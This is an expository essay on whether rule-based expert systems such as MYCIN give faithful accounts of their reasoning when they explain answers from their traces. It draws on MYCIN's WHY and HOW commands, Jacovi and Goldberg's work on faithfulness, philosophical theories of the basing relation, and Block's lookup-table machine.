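# Whether a system that explains its answers by replaying stored facts gives a trustworthy account of its own reasoning

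## How a rule-based program explains itself from its trace

A rule-based system draws conclusions by applying stored if-then rules to stored facts. Researchers have built such systems since the 1960s to capture what specialists know, first in chemistry and then in medicine and other fields. Many of these programs can also answer the question "why?" by printing parts of a trace, which is a record, kept as the program runs, of the facts it consulted and the rules it applied. Whether a reader can trust this output as an account of the program's own reasoning depends on what the program recorded, what it printed and what the reader wanted to know.

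Southwick (1991), in *Explaining reasoning*, traces this style of explanation to MYCIN, a program that a Stanford University group built in the 1970s to advise physicians on drugs for bacterial infections. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the project's own history, describes the program's two main parts. The knowledge base holds the medical rules and facts, and the inference engine applies them. Keeping the two separate helps with explanation because another part of the program can read and print the medical content.

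The explanation facility began as a debugging aid. Edward Shortliffe, whose dissertation grew out of the project, added a command called RULE that displayed the rule under consideration in LISP, the system's programming language. The group then realised that displaying the rule in English would give a physician at least a partial reason for the program's question. According to the group's retrospective, *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, Randall Davis later replaced RULE with WHY, added a command called HOW, and built the record that both commands read.

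### Facts, rules and certainty factors

MYCIN stores each fact as an attribute, an object and a value. For example, it can record that the gram stain of ORGANISM-1 (the result of a dye test that sorts bacteria into two classes) is negative, or that its morphology is coccus (round). Rules link such facts to conclusions. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, prints Rule 009 in both LISP and English. Under this rule, if an organism's gram stain is negative and its morphology is coccus, MYCIN concludes that there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that the organism is Neisseria, the genus that includes the bacteria that cause gonorrhoea and one form of meningitis.

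The .8 is a certainty factor, a number from −1 (disproved) to +1 (known to be true). MYCIN attaches one to every fact about the patient and to the conclusions of most rules. Shortliffe gives the arithmetic in *Details of the Consultation System*. An ordinary condition counts as true only if its factor exceeds .2. The premise takes the lowest factor among its conditions, and the program multiplies this by the rule's factor to get the factor for the conclusion. If a physician is sure of the gram stain (1.0) but less sure of the shape (.7), Rule 009 concludes Neisseria with a factor of .7 × .8 = .56. When another rule supports the same conclusion with factor Y, the earlier factor X rises to X + Y(1 − X), so a second rule with a factor of .5 would raise Neisseria from .56 to .78.

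The ".8" in an explanation is a certainty factor and should not be read as a probability of 80 per cent. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, the group's review of the method, concedes that most certainty factors mix probability with the costs and benefits of treatment, and also reflect the rule writer's doubts about the rule. Pseudomonas, for instance, carries extra weight in burned patients because it often kills and resists common antibiotics. *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* later showed that the original definition of the factors was inconsistent with the functions MYCIN used to combine them.

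A printed explanation copies the rule's number exactly, but a somewhat different number would often have led to the same advice. In 1979 William Clancey and Greg Cooper reran ten test cases after rounding every rule's factor to a coarser scale. With five intervals between 0 and 1, the list of suspected organisms changed in three cases and the recommended therapy in none. With two intervals, the list changed in nine cases and the therapy in three.

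### Working backwards from a goal

MYCIN applies its rules mainly by backward chaining. A backward-chaining program starts from the question it has to answer, finds the rules whose conclusions would answer it, and turns the conditions of those rules into further questions. A forward-chaining program instead derives whatever follows from the facts it has. To identify an organism, MYCIN looks up the list of rules that conclude something about identity, including Rule 009. Rule 009 has a condition on the gram stain, so finding the gram stain becomes a subgoal.

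MYCIN applies its rules with two procedures, MONITOR and FINDOUT. MONITOR checks a rule's conditions in order and rejects the rule as soon as one fails. FINDOUT obtains the value a condition needs. If a laboratory would report that value, FINDOUT asks the physician first and tries rules only if the physician does not know. For other values, it tries rules first and asks only if they give no answer. *Explanation Capabilities of Production-Based Consultation Systems* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977), the original version of the paper on MYCIN's explanations, adds that the program keeps trying rules until the value is certain or no rules remain. The program tries the rules for a goal in an arbitrary order, and its printed explanations give no reason for that order.

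MYCIN asks some standard questions early because physicians expect them. It asks every other question about the patient because it needs the answer to evaluate a rule, so it can explain the question by printing that rule.

### The history tree

As it runs, MYCIN builds what its designers call a history tree, in which each node represents a goal. The node records the number of any question the program asked the user, the rules it tried, whether each rule succeeded, and, if not, which clause failed. When the program has to find a new value to apply a rule, it adds that goal as a branch below the current one.

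In the portion that Scott and colleagues print, the top node is the identity of ORGANISM-1. The program asked for it in question 7 and then tried rules; Rule 009 failed and Rule 003 succeeded. The nodes directly below the identity node are the gram stain (question 11, no rules) and the organism's category, for which Rule 037 succeeded. Another goal, whether the patient acquired the infection in hospital (question 15), is below the category.

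One detail in the published tree does not match the accompanying dialogue. The tree shows Rule 009 failing at clause 1, the gram stain. In the dialogue the gram stain is negative, as the rule requires, but the organism is a rod, so the rule should fail at clause 2. The figure is presumably an illustration rather than a printout from that run. A reader can catch the mismatch only because the log entry names a clause, which is an advantage of logs over looser kinds of explanation.

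### WHY and HOW at question 15

When MYCIN asks at question 15 whether the infection is hospital-acquired, the physician can type WHY instead of answering. MYCIN first prints its interpretation of WHY, "why is it important to know this?" It then moves up one level in the goal tree and prints the higher goal, which is to determine the category of ORGANISM-1, along with Rule 037, which connects the two goals. The organism already meets three of the rule's conditions because it is gram-negative, a rod, and facultative (able to live with or without oxygen). If the remaining condition also holds, that the patient did not acquire the infection in hospital, there is evidence of strength .8 that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a large family of bacteria that includes E. coli. MYCIN also prints the rule's side conclusion, weak evidence (.1) for Pseudomonas aeruginosa.

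If the physician types WHY again, the explanation moves up another level. The program needs the category because Rule 003 uses it to work out the organism's identity. One condition of Rule 003 already holds, since the blood culture came from a sterile source. If the organism also shares certain properties with at least one member of the category, the program proposes the matching members as its identity, with a factor of .9.

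A physician using MYCIN can type HOW and the number of a printed line to ask where the program got that claim. HOW 1.3 asks about the claim that the organism is facultative. MYCIN replies that Rule 027 gave .8 for facultative and .2 for anaerobic, so it took the organism to be facultative. For HOW 1.1, about the gram stain, it prints only "You said so" and a reference to question 11, because the trace ends at an answer the physician typed.

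The table below matches the printed lines with the stored items behind them, following the data structures that Shortliffe and Scott and colleagues describe.

| What MYCIN prints | Stored item behind it |
|---|---|
| Its restatement of WHY | A fixed sentence frame plus the stored English phrase for the current goal |
| "This will aid in determining the category of ORGANISM-1" | The goal one level up in the history tree |
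| The three conditions that already hold | Clauses of Rule 037, checked against the patient's data |
| The condition after "if" | The clause of Rule 037 that created the current goal |
| "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" | The conclusion of Rule 037 and its certainty factor |
| "[RULE037]" | The list of questions, which names the rule behind each one |
| The two lines about Rule 027 | The record of inferences that MYCIN keeps with its rules |
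| "You said so [question 11]" | The list of questions, with the attribute and object each one concerned |

MYCIN picks the phrase "strongly suggestive" by the size of a certainty factor, although the phrase reads like a judgement on this patient. A factor of .8 or more prints as "strongly suggestive", one from .4 up to .8 as "suggestive", and a smaller one as "weakly suggestive". To answer HOW, MYCIN uses records that it keeps apart from the facts. It needs these records to choose the right reply, because a value looks the same in the patient's data whether a rule inferred it or the physician typed it.

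These records also let MYCIN explain why it did not reach a conclusion or use a rule. When a user asks why it ruled out streptococcus, the program searches for rules that could have identified the organism as streptococcus and finds only Rule 033. It reports that this rule requires a coccus and the organism was a rod, so it never tried the rule. When a user asks why it did not use Rule 112, the program answers that the rule would have caused circular reasoning and offers to print the circular chain.

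### Three ways of replaying what a program has stored

The description "a program replaying stored facts" covers three different mechanisms, which deserve different levels of trust.

A program can explain itself by printing text that a programmer wrote in advance, which Swartout (1981) calls canned text in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*. The simplest case is an error message, such as a notice that the patient is too young for the program to treat. Swartout's main objection is that programmers can change the code and the text independently, so it is hard to guarantee that the program does what the text describes. The programmer must also foresee every question. And because the computer handles all strings of text in much the same way, the program cannot adjust how detailed its answer is.

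MYCIN's Rule 037 illustrates how a prewritten explanation could become inaccurate when a rule changes. The version that Shortliffe prints requires the organism to be aerobic and does not mention hospitals. The version behind question 15 requires the organism to be facultative and the infection not to be hospital-acquired. A paragraph written to explain the earlier version would have misdescribed the later one. MYCIN avoided this problem by composing its explanation from the rule it was using at the time.

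A program can instead list the facts it consulted. For the category of ORGANISM-1, the list might read "gram-negative, rod, facultative, not hospital-acquired." The program compiles the list afresh on each run, so, unlike canned text, it does not go out of date. However, the list does not show how each fact affected the answer. An organism's aerobicity (its relation to oxygen) would appear only once, however many rules involved it. When a user asked MYCIN in one consultation how it had used an organism's aerobicity, the program named three rules that had used it, five that had failed because of it, and nine that would have used it but did not succeed.

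Printing the log of the run gives the most detail. When a user asked how MYCIN knew that an organism was E. coli, the program showed the physician's own estimate (.3, from question 9) and then three rules with the running total after each: .47, .55 and .74. If the estimate was the starting point, as the question numbers suggest, a reader can use the combining formula to calculate each rule's own contribution from these totals, which a list of facts would not allow. The contributions are about .24, .15 and .42, so the last rule, Rule 003, supplied the strongest evidence.

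Swartout worked on a similar program, the Digitalis Advisor, which recommended doses of a heart drug. It also kept a trace, and it produced English by simple transformations of its own code. Swartout grants that this method ensures the explanation is consistent with the code, which canned text cannot do.

The assurance is a little weaker in MYCIN. Someone had to write an English phrase by hand for each attribute and function that the rules use, and these phrases are small pieces of canned text. If a phrase is misleading, so is every explanation that contains it. The risk is modest, because about 60 basic functions were enough to express some 400 rules. A more serious weakness is that MYCIN can read its rules but not the code of its inference engine, the part of the program that runs them. Scott and colleagues instead built knowledge of the engine into separate routines, one for each type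 of question. If a programmer changed how the engine rejects rules and forgot to update these routines, the log could be correct while the sentences around it were wrong. If MYCIN read an explanation off its log, that is good evidence, though not proof, that the explanation is faithful, meaning that it states the reasons that actually produced the answer.

### What a user may mean by "why?"

Even an accurate printout may not answer the question the user meant. A person who asks "why?" may want to know which facts the program used, how it computed the answer, or why the answer is right. When MYCIN's designers reviewed inadequate replies, they found simple questions that could mean four or five different things, depending on what the user knew, what was known about the patient and what had come up earlier.

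Swartout saw the difference in informal trials in the spring of 1979, when medical students and fellows ran the Digitalis Advisor and asked questions aloud. One asked how the program had calculated its target for the amount of the drug in the body, which its explanation routines could answer. Another asked why the program recommended a temporary reduction. Swartout had to answer that one himself, explaining that the patient was about to have surgery, which can make people more sensitive to digitalis. The program could not give this reason because its programmers had relied on it when writing the code but had not included it in the code. Swartout compares this to baking a cake successfully without knowing why the recipe calls for baking powder. He did not analyse the transcripts formally, so they show that users ask for justifications but not how often.

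Southwick separates the three meanings with an invented example. A car maintenance program has concluded that a clogged fuel filter caused an engine to die, and the driver asks why. The program could reply that the driver reported a spluttering engine and that it has a rule linking this symptom to the filter. That tells the driver the facts and the rule it used. It could reply that there are three engine subsystems to check and that it began with the fuel system because the symptoms suggested a fault there, which tells the driver how it approached the problem. Or it could reply that a clogged filter stops petrol from reaching the carburettor, which tells the driver why the diagnosis makes sense.

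These replies require different information. The one about the spluttering engine needs only the rules and the log. The reply about subsystems also needs an explicit record of the program's strategy, which ordinary rule-based systems leave implicit in the order of their rules and tasks. The reply about petrol needs a causal model of the engine, which may be in a separate database that the program never used during the diagnosis. A clogged filter keeps petrol from reaching the engine however the program arrived at its diagnosis, so the driver has not yet learned anything about the program from this reply.

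## What makes an explanation faithful

An explanation is faithful if it states the reasons that actually produced the answer. It can be true and convincing without being faithful, as the reply about petrol was. Two small invented programs show why a reader cannot tell from the explanation alone whether it is faithful.

Program A holds Rule 009 from MYCIN, which identifies a gram-negative coccus as probable Neisseria. When a user enters a gram-negative coccus, Program A checks the rule's two conditions, applies the rule and prints "Neisseria, because the organism is gram-negative and a coccus (Rule 009)."

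Program B looks up its answers in a table instead of applying rules. A programmer filled in the table by hand, with one row for each combination of findings, and the row for gram-negative cocci contains the name Neisseria. After Program B fetches the name, a separate routine searches a list of rules for one that fits both the findings and the answer. It finds Rule 009, and Program B prints the same sentence as Program A. Suppose the table always agrees with the rules, so the two programs print the same output for every organism. The table need not be large by modern standards, since twenty yes-or-no findings would take 1,048,576 rows.

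Program A's explanation is faithful. Program B's is not, because Rule 009 had no part in producing its answer.

### How faithfulness differs from its neighbours

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, urge researchers to measure faithfulness separately from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. Programs A and B print the same sentence, so their explanations are equally plausible. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. A judge who believes the attached explanation reflects the software's reasoning may act on it, so a plausible but unfaithful explanation could be the worst outcome.

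An unfaithful explanation can help people make better decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights parts of a text as the supposed reasons for its answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the highlighted words more convincing than the punctuation, so they would accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, even though the highlighting has nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. A trial in which explanations improve people's decisions is therefore no evidence that the explanations are faithful. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, calls this kind of usefulness utility and treats it as a separate quality from plausibility and faithfulness.

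Faithfulness also differs from correctness, because a program can explain a wrong answer faithfully. Suppose a typo makes Rule 009 conclude that the organism is a streptococcus. Program A then prints a wrong answer with a faithful explanation, and a bacteriologist who reads it can spot the faulty rule. For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg advise against testing faithfulness by comparing explanations with the ones people would give for the right answer.

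They go further and argue that people should not judge faithfulness at all, since anyone who understood the system would not need an explanation. This seems too strong for rule-based programs. A programmer can understand every line of Program A and still need the log to find out which rules it applied to yesterday's patient. Their conclusion does hold for a reader who has only the printed sentence.

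A faithful explanation can also be incomplete. Program A's sentence leaves out any rules the program tried without success and why it tried its rules in that order. Whether these gaps make the explanation incomplete depends on how much detail the reader wants.

Builders of expert systems, which are programs that give specialist advice, called a similar requirement "fidelity". It is the first of nine requirements listed in *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility* (Moore and Paris, 1991). An explanation has fidelity if it accurately reflects the system's knowledge and reasoning. To ensure this, Moore and Paris say, the explanation facility must compose its text directly from the knowledge that the system uses to solve problems. Program B breaks this requirement because it doesn't use its list of rules to find the answer.

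However, MYCIN can give an explanation that accurately describes its knowledge but not its reasoning in any particular consultation. When a user asks how it decides that an organism might be Pseudomonas aeruginosa, it replies that the relevant rules generally use the site of the culture, the gram stain and the morphology. Scott and colleagues explain that MYCIN takes this answer from summaries it generates by reading its own rules.

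Jacovi and Goldberg report that researchers now also use "fidelity" for how often a simplified model of a system, such as a list of rules, makes the same decisions as the system. By that measure, Program A's rules would score 100 per cent as an explanation of Program B, even though Program B does not use them.

### Having a reason and acting on it

Philosophers have drawn much the same distinction for people. In a 1963 paper reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), Davidson argued that someone can have a reason for an action and perform it, but not for that reason. In one of his examples, a driver raises an arm while approaching a turn. The driver knows that a signal is due and that raising an arm is the way to give one. These facts show that the driver had a reason to raise the arm, but not that the driver raised it for that reason, since the driver might have been waving to a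 friend.

Davidson argued that a reason explains an action only if it also caused the action. Many philosophers at the time, influenced by Wittgenstein, thought that a reason explains an action by fitting it into a familiar pattern of rules and purposes, and that causes play no part in the explanation. Davidson agreed that reasons place actions in such patterns, but he argued that this does not fully account for the word "because". Program B's explanation lacks the causal connection that Davidson required. Its answer conforms to Rule 009, which is on its list, but the rule did not cause the answer. The comparison does not depend on whether programs have beliefs or desires.

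The basing relation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, links a belief to a reason for which the person holds it. Bondy and Carter's *The Superstitious Lawyer’s Inference* illustrates it with Sam, who believes that it will rain today. In one version, Sam has seen a reliable forecast that gives a 95 per cent chance of rain, but does not trust forecasts and simply woke up feeling sure. In another, Sam believes it because of a horoscope. If Sam cited the forecast in the first case, the explanation would contain good evidence of rain but would be unfaithful, because the forecast is not why Sam believes it. If Sam cited the horoscope in the second, the explanation would be faithful, although the reason is a bad one.

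Keith Lehrer published a case in 1971 that divides philosophers. A lawyer's client is accused of eight gruesome murders. All the evidence indicates that the client committed seven of them, and everyone assumes the client committed the eighth too. The lawyer has absolute faith in tarot cards, which indicate that the client is innocent of the eighth murder, so the lawyer comes to believe it. The lawyer then re-examines the evidence and finds a complicated line of reasoning that proves the same conclusion. But the lawyer, like everyone else, badly wants to believe that the killer of all eight victims has been found. The reasoning alone could not overcome this wish, so only the cards sustain the belief.

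Lehrer thought the reasoning still gives the lawyer knowledge, which would mean that a person can base a belief on a reason that does not cause it. Alvin Goldman disagreed, replying that if the lawyer believes the client is innocent solely because of the cards, the lawyer neither knows this nor is justified in believing it.

Bondy and Carter defend part of Lehrer's view with a simpler case. Brain scientists have altered a lawyer's mind so that evidence about her client's guilt or innocence has no effect on what she believes. She reasons carefully through the evidence anyway and recognises that it supports her belief that her client is innocent. Bondy and Carter argue that she has inferred her client's innocence from the evidence, and that drawing this inference is enough to base her belief on the evidence, whatever caused the belief. They do not argue that Lehrer's lawyer has knowledge, because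 he could easily have drawn a different card.

The causal reading is the one that matters for a program's explanations, whoever is right about human justification. Someone who hears the superstitious lawyer cite the evidence would expect the lawyer to change their mind if that evidence were discredited, but the lawyer would go on believing the cards. Similarly, a user who reads "Rule 009" expects that correcting the rule would correct the answer, which is true of Program A but not of Program B.

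Some philosophers hold that a person bases a belief on a reason simply by believing that the reason is a good one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the counterexample of Ezekiel, who accepts whatever his cult leader tells him, including that his belief in God is a good reason for everything else he believes. It would be odd to conclude that all his other beliefs now rest on his belief in God. Program B's matching routine similarly attaches Rule 009 to an answer that has already come from elsewhere.

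On Marshall Swain's theory, a belief is based on the reasons that caused it and also, roughly, on those that would have caused it if the actual cause had been absent. A program could have such a backup if it looked in a table first and applied its rules only when a row was blank. When the table supplied the answer, Rule 009 would have produced the same answer without it. Joseph Tolliver objected with the case of a student who measures a pendulum's length and calculates its period from that. Without the measurement, the student could have worked out the length from the period, so Swain's theory implies that the student's belief about the length is based on the period, when the student actually reasoned from length to period. A faithful explanation of a program's answer likewise has to distinguish the process that produced it from any backup that would have.

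### Deleting the rule

On the dispositional account of basing described in *Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy, 2017), a person bases a belief on a reason if, roughly, they are disposed to revise or give up the belief when they lose the reason. The deletion test applies this idea to a program. The tester removes a stated reason, reruns the program and checks whether the answer changes.

If the tester deletes Rule 009, Program A stops answering Neisseria, assuming no other rule gives that answer. Program B still answers Neisseria, but its matching routine can no longer find the rule to print. Apart from reading the code, deleting the rule is the only way to tell the two programs apart. Entering more organisms or changing the findings would not help, because the outputs always agree. For example, if the user changes the shape from coccus to rod, both programs change their answers, since Program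 B uses the findings to select a row. Program B's explanation is partly right, because its answer does depend on the gram stain and the shape.

Many published tests of faithfulness would not distinguish the two programs. Jacovi and Goldberg describe erasure tests, in which researchers remove the parts of the input that an explanation marks as important and check that the output changes. Both programs would pass such a test because it removes findings but leaves the rules unchanged. Jacovi and Goldberg also identify an assumption behind much of this research, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. They do not defend this assumption, and Programs A and B are a counterexample to it.

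Deleting the rule can mislead too, as some variations on the two programs show.

| Program | Effect of deleting Rule 009 | Did Rule 009 produce the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Program A | Neisseria disappears | Yes |
| Program A with a second rule that also supports Neisseria | Neisseria remains | Yes, together with the other rule |
| Program A with a store of past answers | Neisseria remains for any case it has seen before | Only the first time |
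| Program B | Neisseria remains | No |
| Program B, altered to withhold any answer that it cannot match to a rule | Neisseria disappears | No |

When a second rule supports the same answer, the test can suggest that Rule 009 did nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares this redundancy to a table with four legs at the corners and a fifth in the centre. The table would stand without the centre leg, but it would also stand on that leg alone. In MYCIN, the rule's contribution would show up in the certainty factor, which would fall from .78 to .5 if Rule 009 were deleted from the earlier Neisseria example. A program that answers only yes or no would show no such change, although computer scientists have formal versions of the test that can account for redundancy.

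The altered Program B produces the opposite error. Without Rule 009 it prints nothing, so the rule appears to be the reason for the answer, but the name Neisseria came from the table. The rule only determined whether the program would print it. Philosophers call a similar problem deviant causation. In Alvin Plantinga's example, someone is so rattled by seeing Sylvia that they drop a cup of tea, scald their leg, and come to believe that it hurts. They would not have formed this belief without seeing Sylvia, but seeing her is not their reason for it.

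Kevin McCain counts only the direct causes of a belief as its basis. This excludes Sylvia, but it also excludes the earlier steps in ordinary reasoning. If Sally infers a second claim from a first and a third from the second, his theory implies that she does not base the third on the first, even though the third depends on the first. The same restriction would limit a program's stated reasons to the last rule in a chain. MYCIN's WHY and HOW commands largely avoid this problem because they print one link at a time, and a tester can check each link separately.

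### A machine that stores every "because"

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) imagines an extreme version of Program B. A team of programmers records every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one side always replies sensibly. When a user types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next sentence. After the user replies, it looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. In another version, the programmers arrange the conversations as a tree, with one stored response to each thing the user might type. If they chose the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give, the machine would converse as well as she does, but Block thinks it would have "the intelligence of a toaster".

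Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it. A later reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, disputes this, arguing that the linguistic behaviour of Block's machine, not its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence. This dispute does not arise for faithfulness, which by definition concerns how the system produced its answer.

Suppose the user describes a gram-negative coccus and Block's machine types "Neisseria". The user asks why, and the machine types "Because it is gram-negative and a coccus." In the tree version, this explanation is stored below the answer. If someone deleted the explanation, the machine would still answer "Neisseria". Further questions would not reveal that the machine is replaying stored text, because the programmers have stored a sensible reply to each one. The machine typed both replies because they came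 next in a stored conversation that matched what the user had typed.

The programmers could have stored that last explanation as the reply to "why?". The machine would then give a faithful explanation, although it would still be looking up the words. Canned text can therefore be faithful, but nothing keeps it faithful when the program changes.

The programmers did reason about the organism. Block compares the machine with a two-way radio, which also gives intelligent replies without being intelligent. The person at the other end of a radio hears the question, so an explanation given over the radio can faithfully report that person's reasoning. The machine's programmers never hear the question, and although their stored "because" may record why they chose the answer, it does not describe what the machine did. In a similar example from Block, Jones plays chess against two grandmasters at once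 by copying each one's moves against the other. If Jones also repeated the grandmasters' comments, spectators would hear excellent chess analysis that had nothing to do with how Jones chose the moves.

Nobody could build the full machine with ordinary resources. Block considers an estimate of 10^1500 conversations, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. He says his argument requires only that the machine be logically possible, and he suggests that a cut-down version might be feasible. The machine's size hardly matters for explanations, because Program B does the same thing for one narrow question with an ordinary table.

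### Whether a trace is faithful by construction

Users can rarely delete rules from a program and rerun it. If they trust an explanation from a trace, they usually rely on an argument about how the program works:

1. The answer came from applying rules to facts.
2. The log records those applications.
3. The program generates its explanation from the log.
4. Therefore, the explanation states the reasoning that produced the answer.

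Swartout writes that because such explanations reflect the code directly, "consistency between explanation and code is assured". Program B lacks this assurance because its rules and its table can become inconsistent.

Jacovi and Goldberg would still ask for a test, because they warn that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone has verified it. Their example is attention, which language-processing models use to give some parts of the input more weight than others. Researchers had treated these weights as a built-in explanation, but later studies cast doubt on whether they were faithful. The argument for traces is stronger because, apart from some problems of wording, its conclusion follows if its premises are true. But the premises are factual claims about a program, and any of them could be false.

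The answer may not have come entirely from rules. For instance, when MYCIN is certain that an organism is a rod, it excludes every other shape, including coccus, without applying a medical rule. It can report this step only because a programmer provided for it. Swartout's system cannot explain its most basic operations, such as addition and multiplication, though he considers this omission usually harmless. Omitting a larger calculation done outside the rules would be more serious. Suppose a rule has the condition "if the risk score is above 0.7" and a separate statistical program calculates the score. The trace would show that the patient met the condition, but not why the score was high.

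A store of past answers creates a different problem. If Program A saves its answers and logs, it can print an old answer with the old explanation when the same case comes up again. If someone has corrected Rule 009 in the meantime, both are out of date. Human memory raises a similar puzzle. Most people cannot remember how they learned that tigers are native to Asia. Some philosophers think the belief still rests on its forgotten source, while others think a reason must be one the person still has. A program can avoid the puzzle by printing when it worked out the answer and which version of the rule it used.

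The log may also be inaccurate, particularly if separate code writes it. Swartout's Digitalis Advisor reduced the dose for patients with too much calcium in the blood. One step set the reduction factor to 0.75, and another added the condition to a list of reasons for the reduction. If a programmer had removed only the second step, the program would still have reduced the dose, but the list would have omitted the reason. The Advisor also kept an execution trace, which would still have shown the change in the factor. An automatic trace of every step is safer than a list that each part of the program has to update. A record that the program itself needs later is safer still, because mistakes in it are likely to cause visible mistakes in the answers.

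The explanation may contain claims that do not come from the log. Some of MYCIN's replies depend heavily on knowledge of the inference engine that programmers wrote into its explanation routines. When a user asked whether it had found out about a patient's blood count, MYCIN replied that it had never had reason to. It would have needed the blood count only for Rule 109, which helps decide whether an organism is a contaminant, and it had never needed to decide that. The log shows that MYCIN did not look for the blood count. The reason it gave comes from the routine's built-in account of when the engine looks for information, so that reason could be wrong even if the log was accurate.

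MYCIN's simpler replies are more reliable. To explain how it knows something, it can fill in a template such as "I used [rule] to conclude that..." with items from the history tree. This is much less risky than using a finished paragraph, because the details that vary between patients still come from the history tree. Moore and Paris would object even to this, since they reject templates that a programmer writes in advance.

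Even if all three premises are true, an explanation can mislead by what it leaves out. In the consultation where three rules supported E. coli, Rule 084 contributed the least. An explanation that mentioned only Rule 084 would contain no false statement, but it would give the reader the wrong idea of which rules mainly supported the conclusion.

Moore and Paris's own system chooses its reasons to persuade the user. One program built with it advises programmers on style and recommends replacing the command SETQ with SETF. The program's knowledge base contains many differences between the two commands, and the explanation planner picks the one that makes code easier to maintain, which is that SETF has more general uses. The explanation comes from the system's own knowledge, as fidelity requires, but it is faithful only if the same difference also led the program to make the recommendation. A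 planner that chooses reasons for their effect on the user does not guarantee this.

A faithful explanation can also mislead through its wording. In Swartout's trials, a user of the Digitalis Advisor had to say whether a patient's renal function was stable, and was not sure whether "stable" covered kidneys that were working abnormally but not getting worse. Swartout confirmed that it did. If the program had later given stable renal function as a reason, the explanation would have been faithful, but a reader could have thought the kidneys were healthy.

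A literal printout can also hide the main point. When the Advisor explained how it had dealt with a patient's myxedema, a thyroid condition, three of the four steps it listed were record-keeping. The remaining step set a "factor of reduction" to 0.67, which indicated only indirectly that the program was going to lower the dose. Swartout thought the record-keeping steps were more likely to confuse physicians than to help them.

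### Machine code and the level of description

A sceptic could object that even Program A's answer did not really come from Rule 009. The computer executed a long series of machine instructions, and the rule is just a convenient description of them. If so, no explanation in terms of rules is faithful, however thorough the program's log is.

The objection does not account for one event having several true descriptions. In Davidson's example, a man flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and unknowingly alerts a prowler. Davidson counts this as one action with four descriptions. Wanting to turn on the light explains why the man flipped the switch but not why he alerted the prowler, so an explanation has to specify which description it is explaining. Similarly, an engineer can describe a run of Program A as a series of voltages, a series of machine instructions or the application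 of Rule 009. Scott and colleagues chose to explain MYCIN at the level of rules. They considered it enough to print the rules if these showed why the program acted "without getting into programming details".

The description in terms of rules is accurate because Program A contains a separate item for Rule 009 and checks the conditions in it. If someone changes "coccus" to "rod" in that item, the program starts to identify gram-negative rods as Neisseria, as a reader of the edited rule would expect. The computer carries out these steps through machine instructions, so the two descriptions are compatible. Program B also runs on machine instructions, but it does not reach its answer by applying Rule 009 at any level of description.

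Program B could appear faithful if the chosen level of detail were too coarse, because its answers agree with Rule 009 and someone who looked only at inputs and outputs would have nothing to add. An explanation of how a program reached its answer has to cover the steps between input and output.

Whether an explanation is faithful also depends on where the process it describes begins. Suppose a programmer creates Program B's table by running Program A on every combination of findings, then gives users only the table. Deleting Rule 009 from Program A would change the answer only if the programmer then rebuilt the table. This row of the table therefore came from Rule 009, but Program B did not apply the rule to this patient's organism. An explanation should make clear whether it describes how the table was made or what the program did for this patient.

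Neural networks learn from examples and do not store separate rules. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that any explanation of such a model loses information, so it will differ from the model's actual reasoning for some inputs. They therefore propose measuring faithfulness by degrees. Their argument is weaker for a rule-based program, whose log can be an exact record of the rules it applied, even though it leaves out the machine instructions. Degrees are still useful when explanations are faithful for only some inputs. For example, if Program A stores its past answers and reprints the old logs without a date, its explanations are faithful for new cases but not for repeated ones.

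## What an accurate trace leaves out

William Clancey, who worked on MYCIN's explanation routines, discovered how much an accurate trace can omit when he tried to use MYCIN for teaching. Formal evaluations had shown that MYCIN diagnosed infections well, so its rules looked like good material for medical students. Clancey built GUIDON, a program that used the rules and the explanation facility to tutor students through dialogue. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1982) describes his surprise at how little the facility could help a student. The printouts were accurate, but a student also needs to know why a rule is right and why the program used it when it did, and MYCIN had recorded neither. His evidence is mainly a close reading of the rules, not a trial with students.

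### Why one question came before another

The table lists some of the questions that MYCIN asked in a consultation about meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. For each question, it gives the rule that needed the answer and the main organism that rule supports.

| Question | Rule | Organism |
|---|---|---|
| 32. Neurosurgery? | 511 | E. coli |
| 33. Crowded living conditions? | 533 | Neisseria |
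| 34. Alcoholism? | 535 | Pneumococcus |
| 38. Spleen removed? | 559 | Pneumococcus |
| 39. Burns? | 578 | Pseudomonas |

MYCIN asked three questions about other matters between its questions about alcoholism and the loss of the spleen, even though both conditions point to the pneumococcus. It asked in that order because it collects all the rules that bear on a goal and tries them by rule number, an order Clancey calls "fixed, but completely arbitrary".

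A physician who typed WHY at question 34 would see Rule 535, which uses the answer. But if the physician meant "why ask this before asking about the spleen?", the true answer is that MYCIN tries Rule 535 before Rule 559 because its number is lower. Physicians usually form hypotheses and choose questions to test them, so a student who took MYCIN's sequence as a model would be learning an order set by rule numbers.

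By contrast, a rule's author chooses the order of the conditions within it. Rule 535 is one of about 40 rules that begin with the same three conditions: the infection is meningitis, only circumstantial evidence is available, and the meningitis is bacterial. Reordering these conditions wouldn't change the rule's logical meaning, but MYCIN checks them in order, so putting meningitis first makes it determine what kind of infection the patient has before it checks whether the meningitis is bacterial.

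Clancey listed MYCIN's goals in the order the program finished them and found a plan that runs from the general to the specific. The program works out whether there is an infection, then whether it is meningitis, then whether it is bacterial, and finally which bacteria the treatment should cover. MYCIN's developers built this plan into the rules by arranging the conditions in order, but they did not write it down anywhere. A reader of the trace therefore cannot tell which orderings are deliberate and which are arbitrary.

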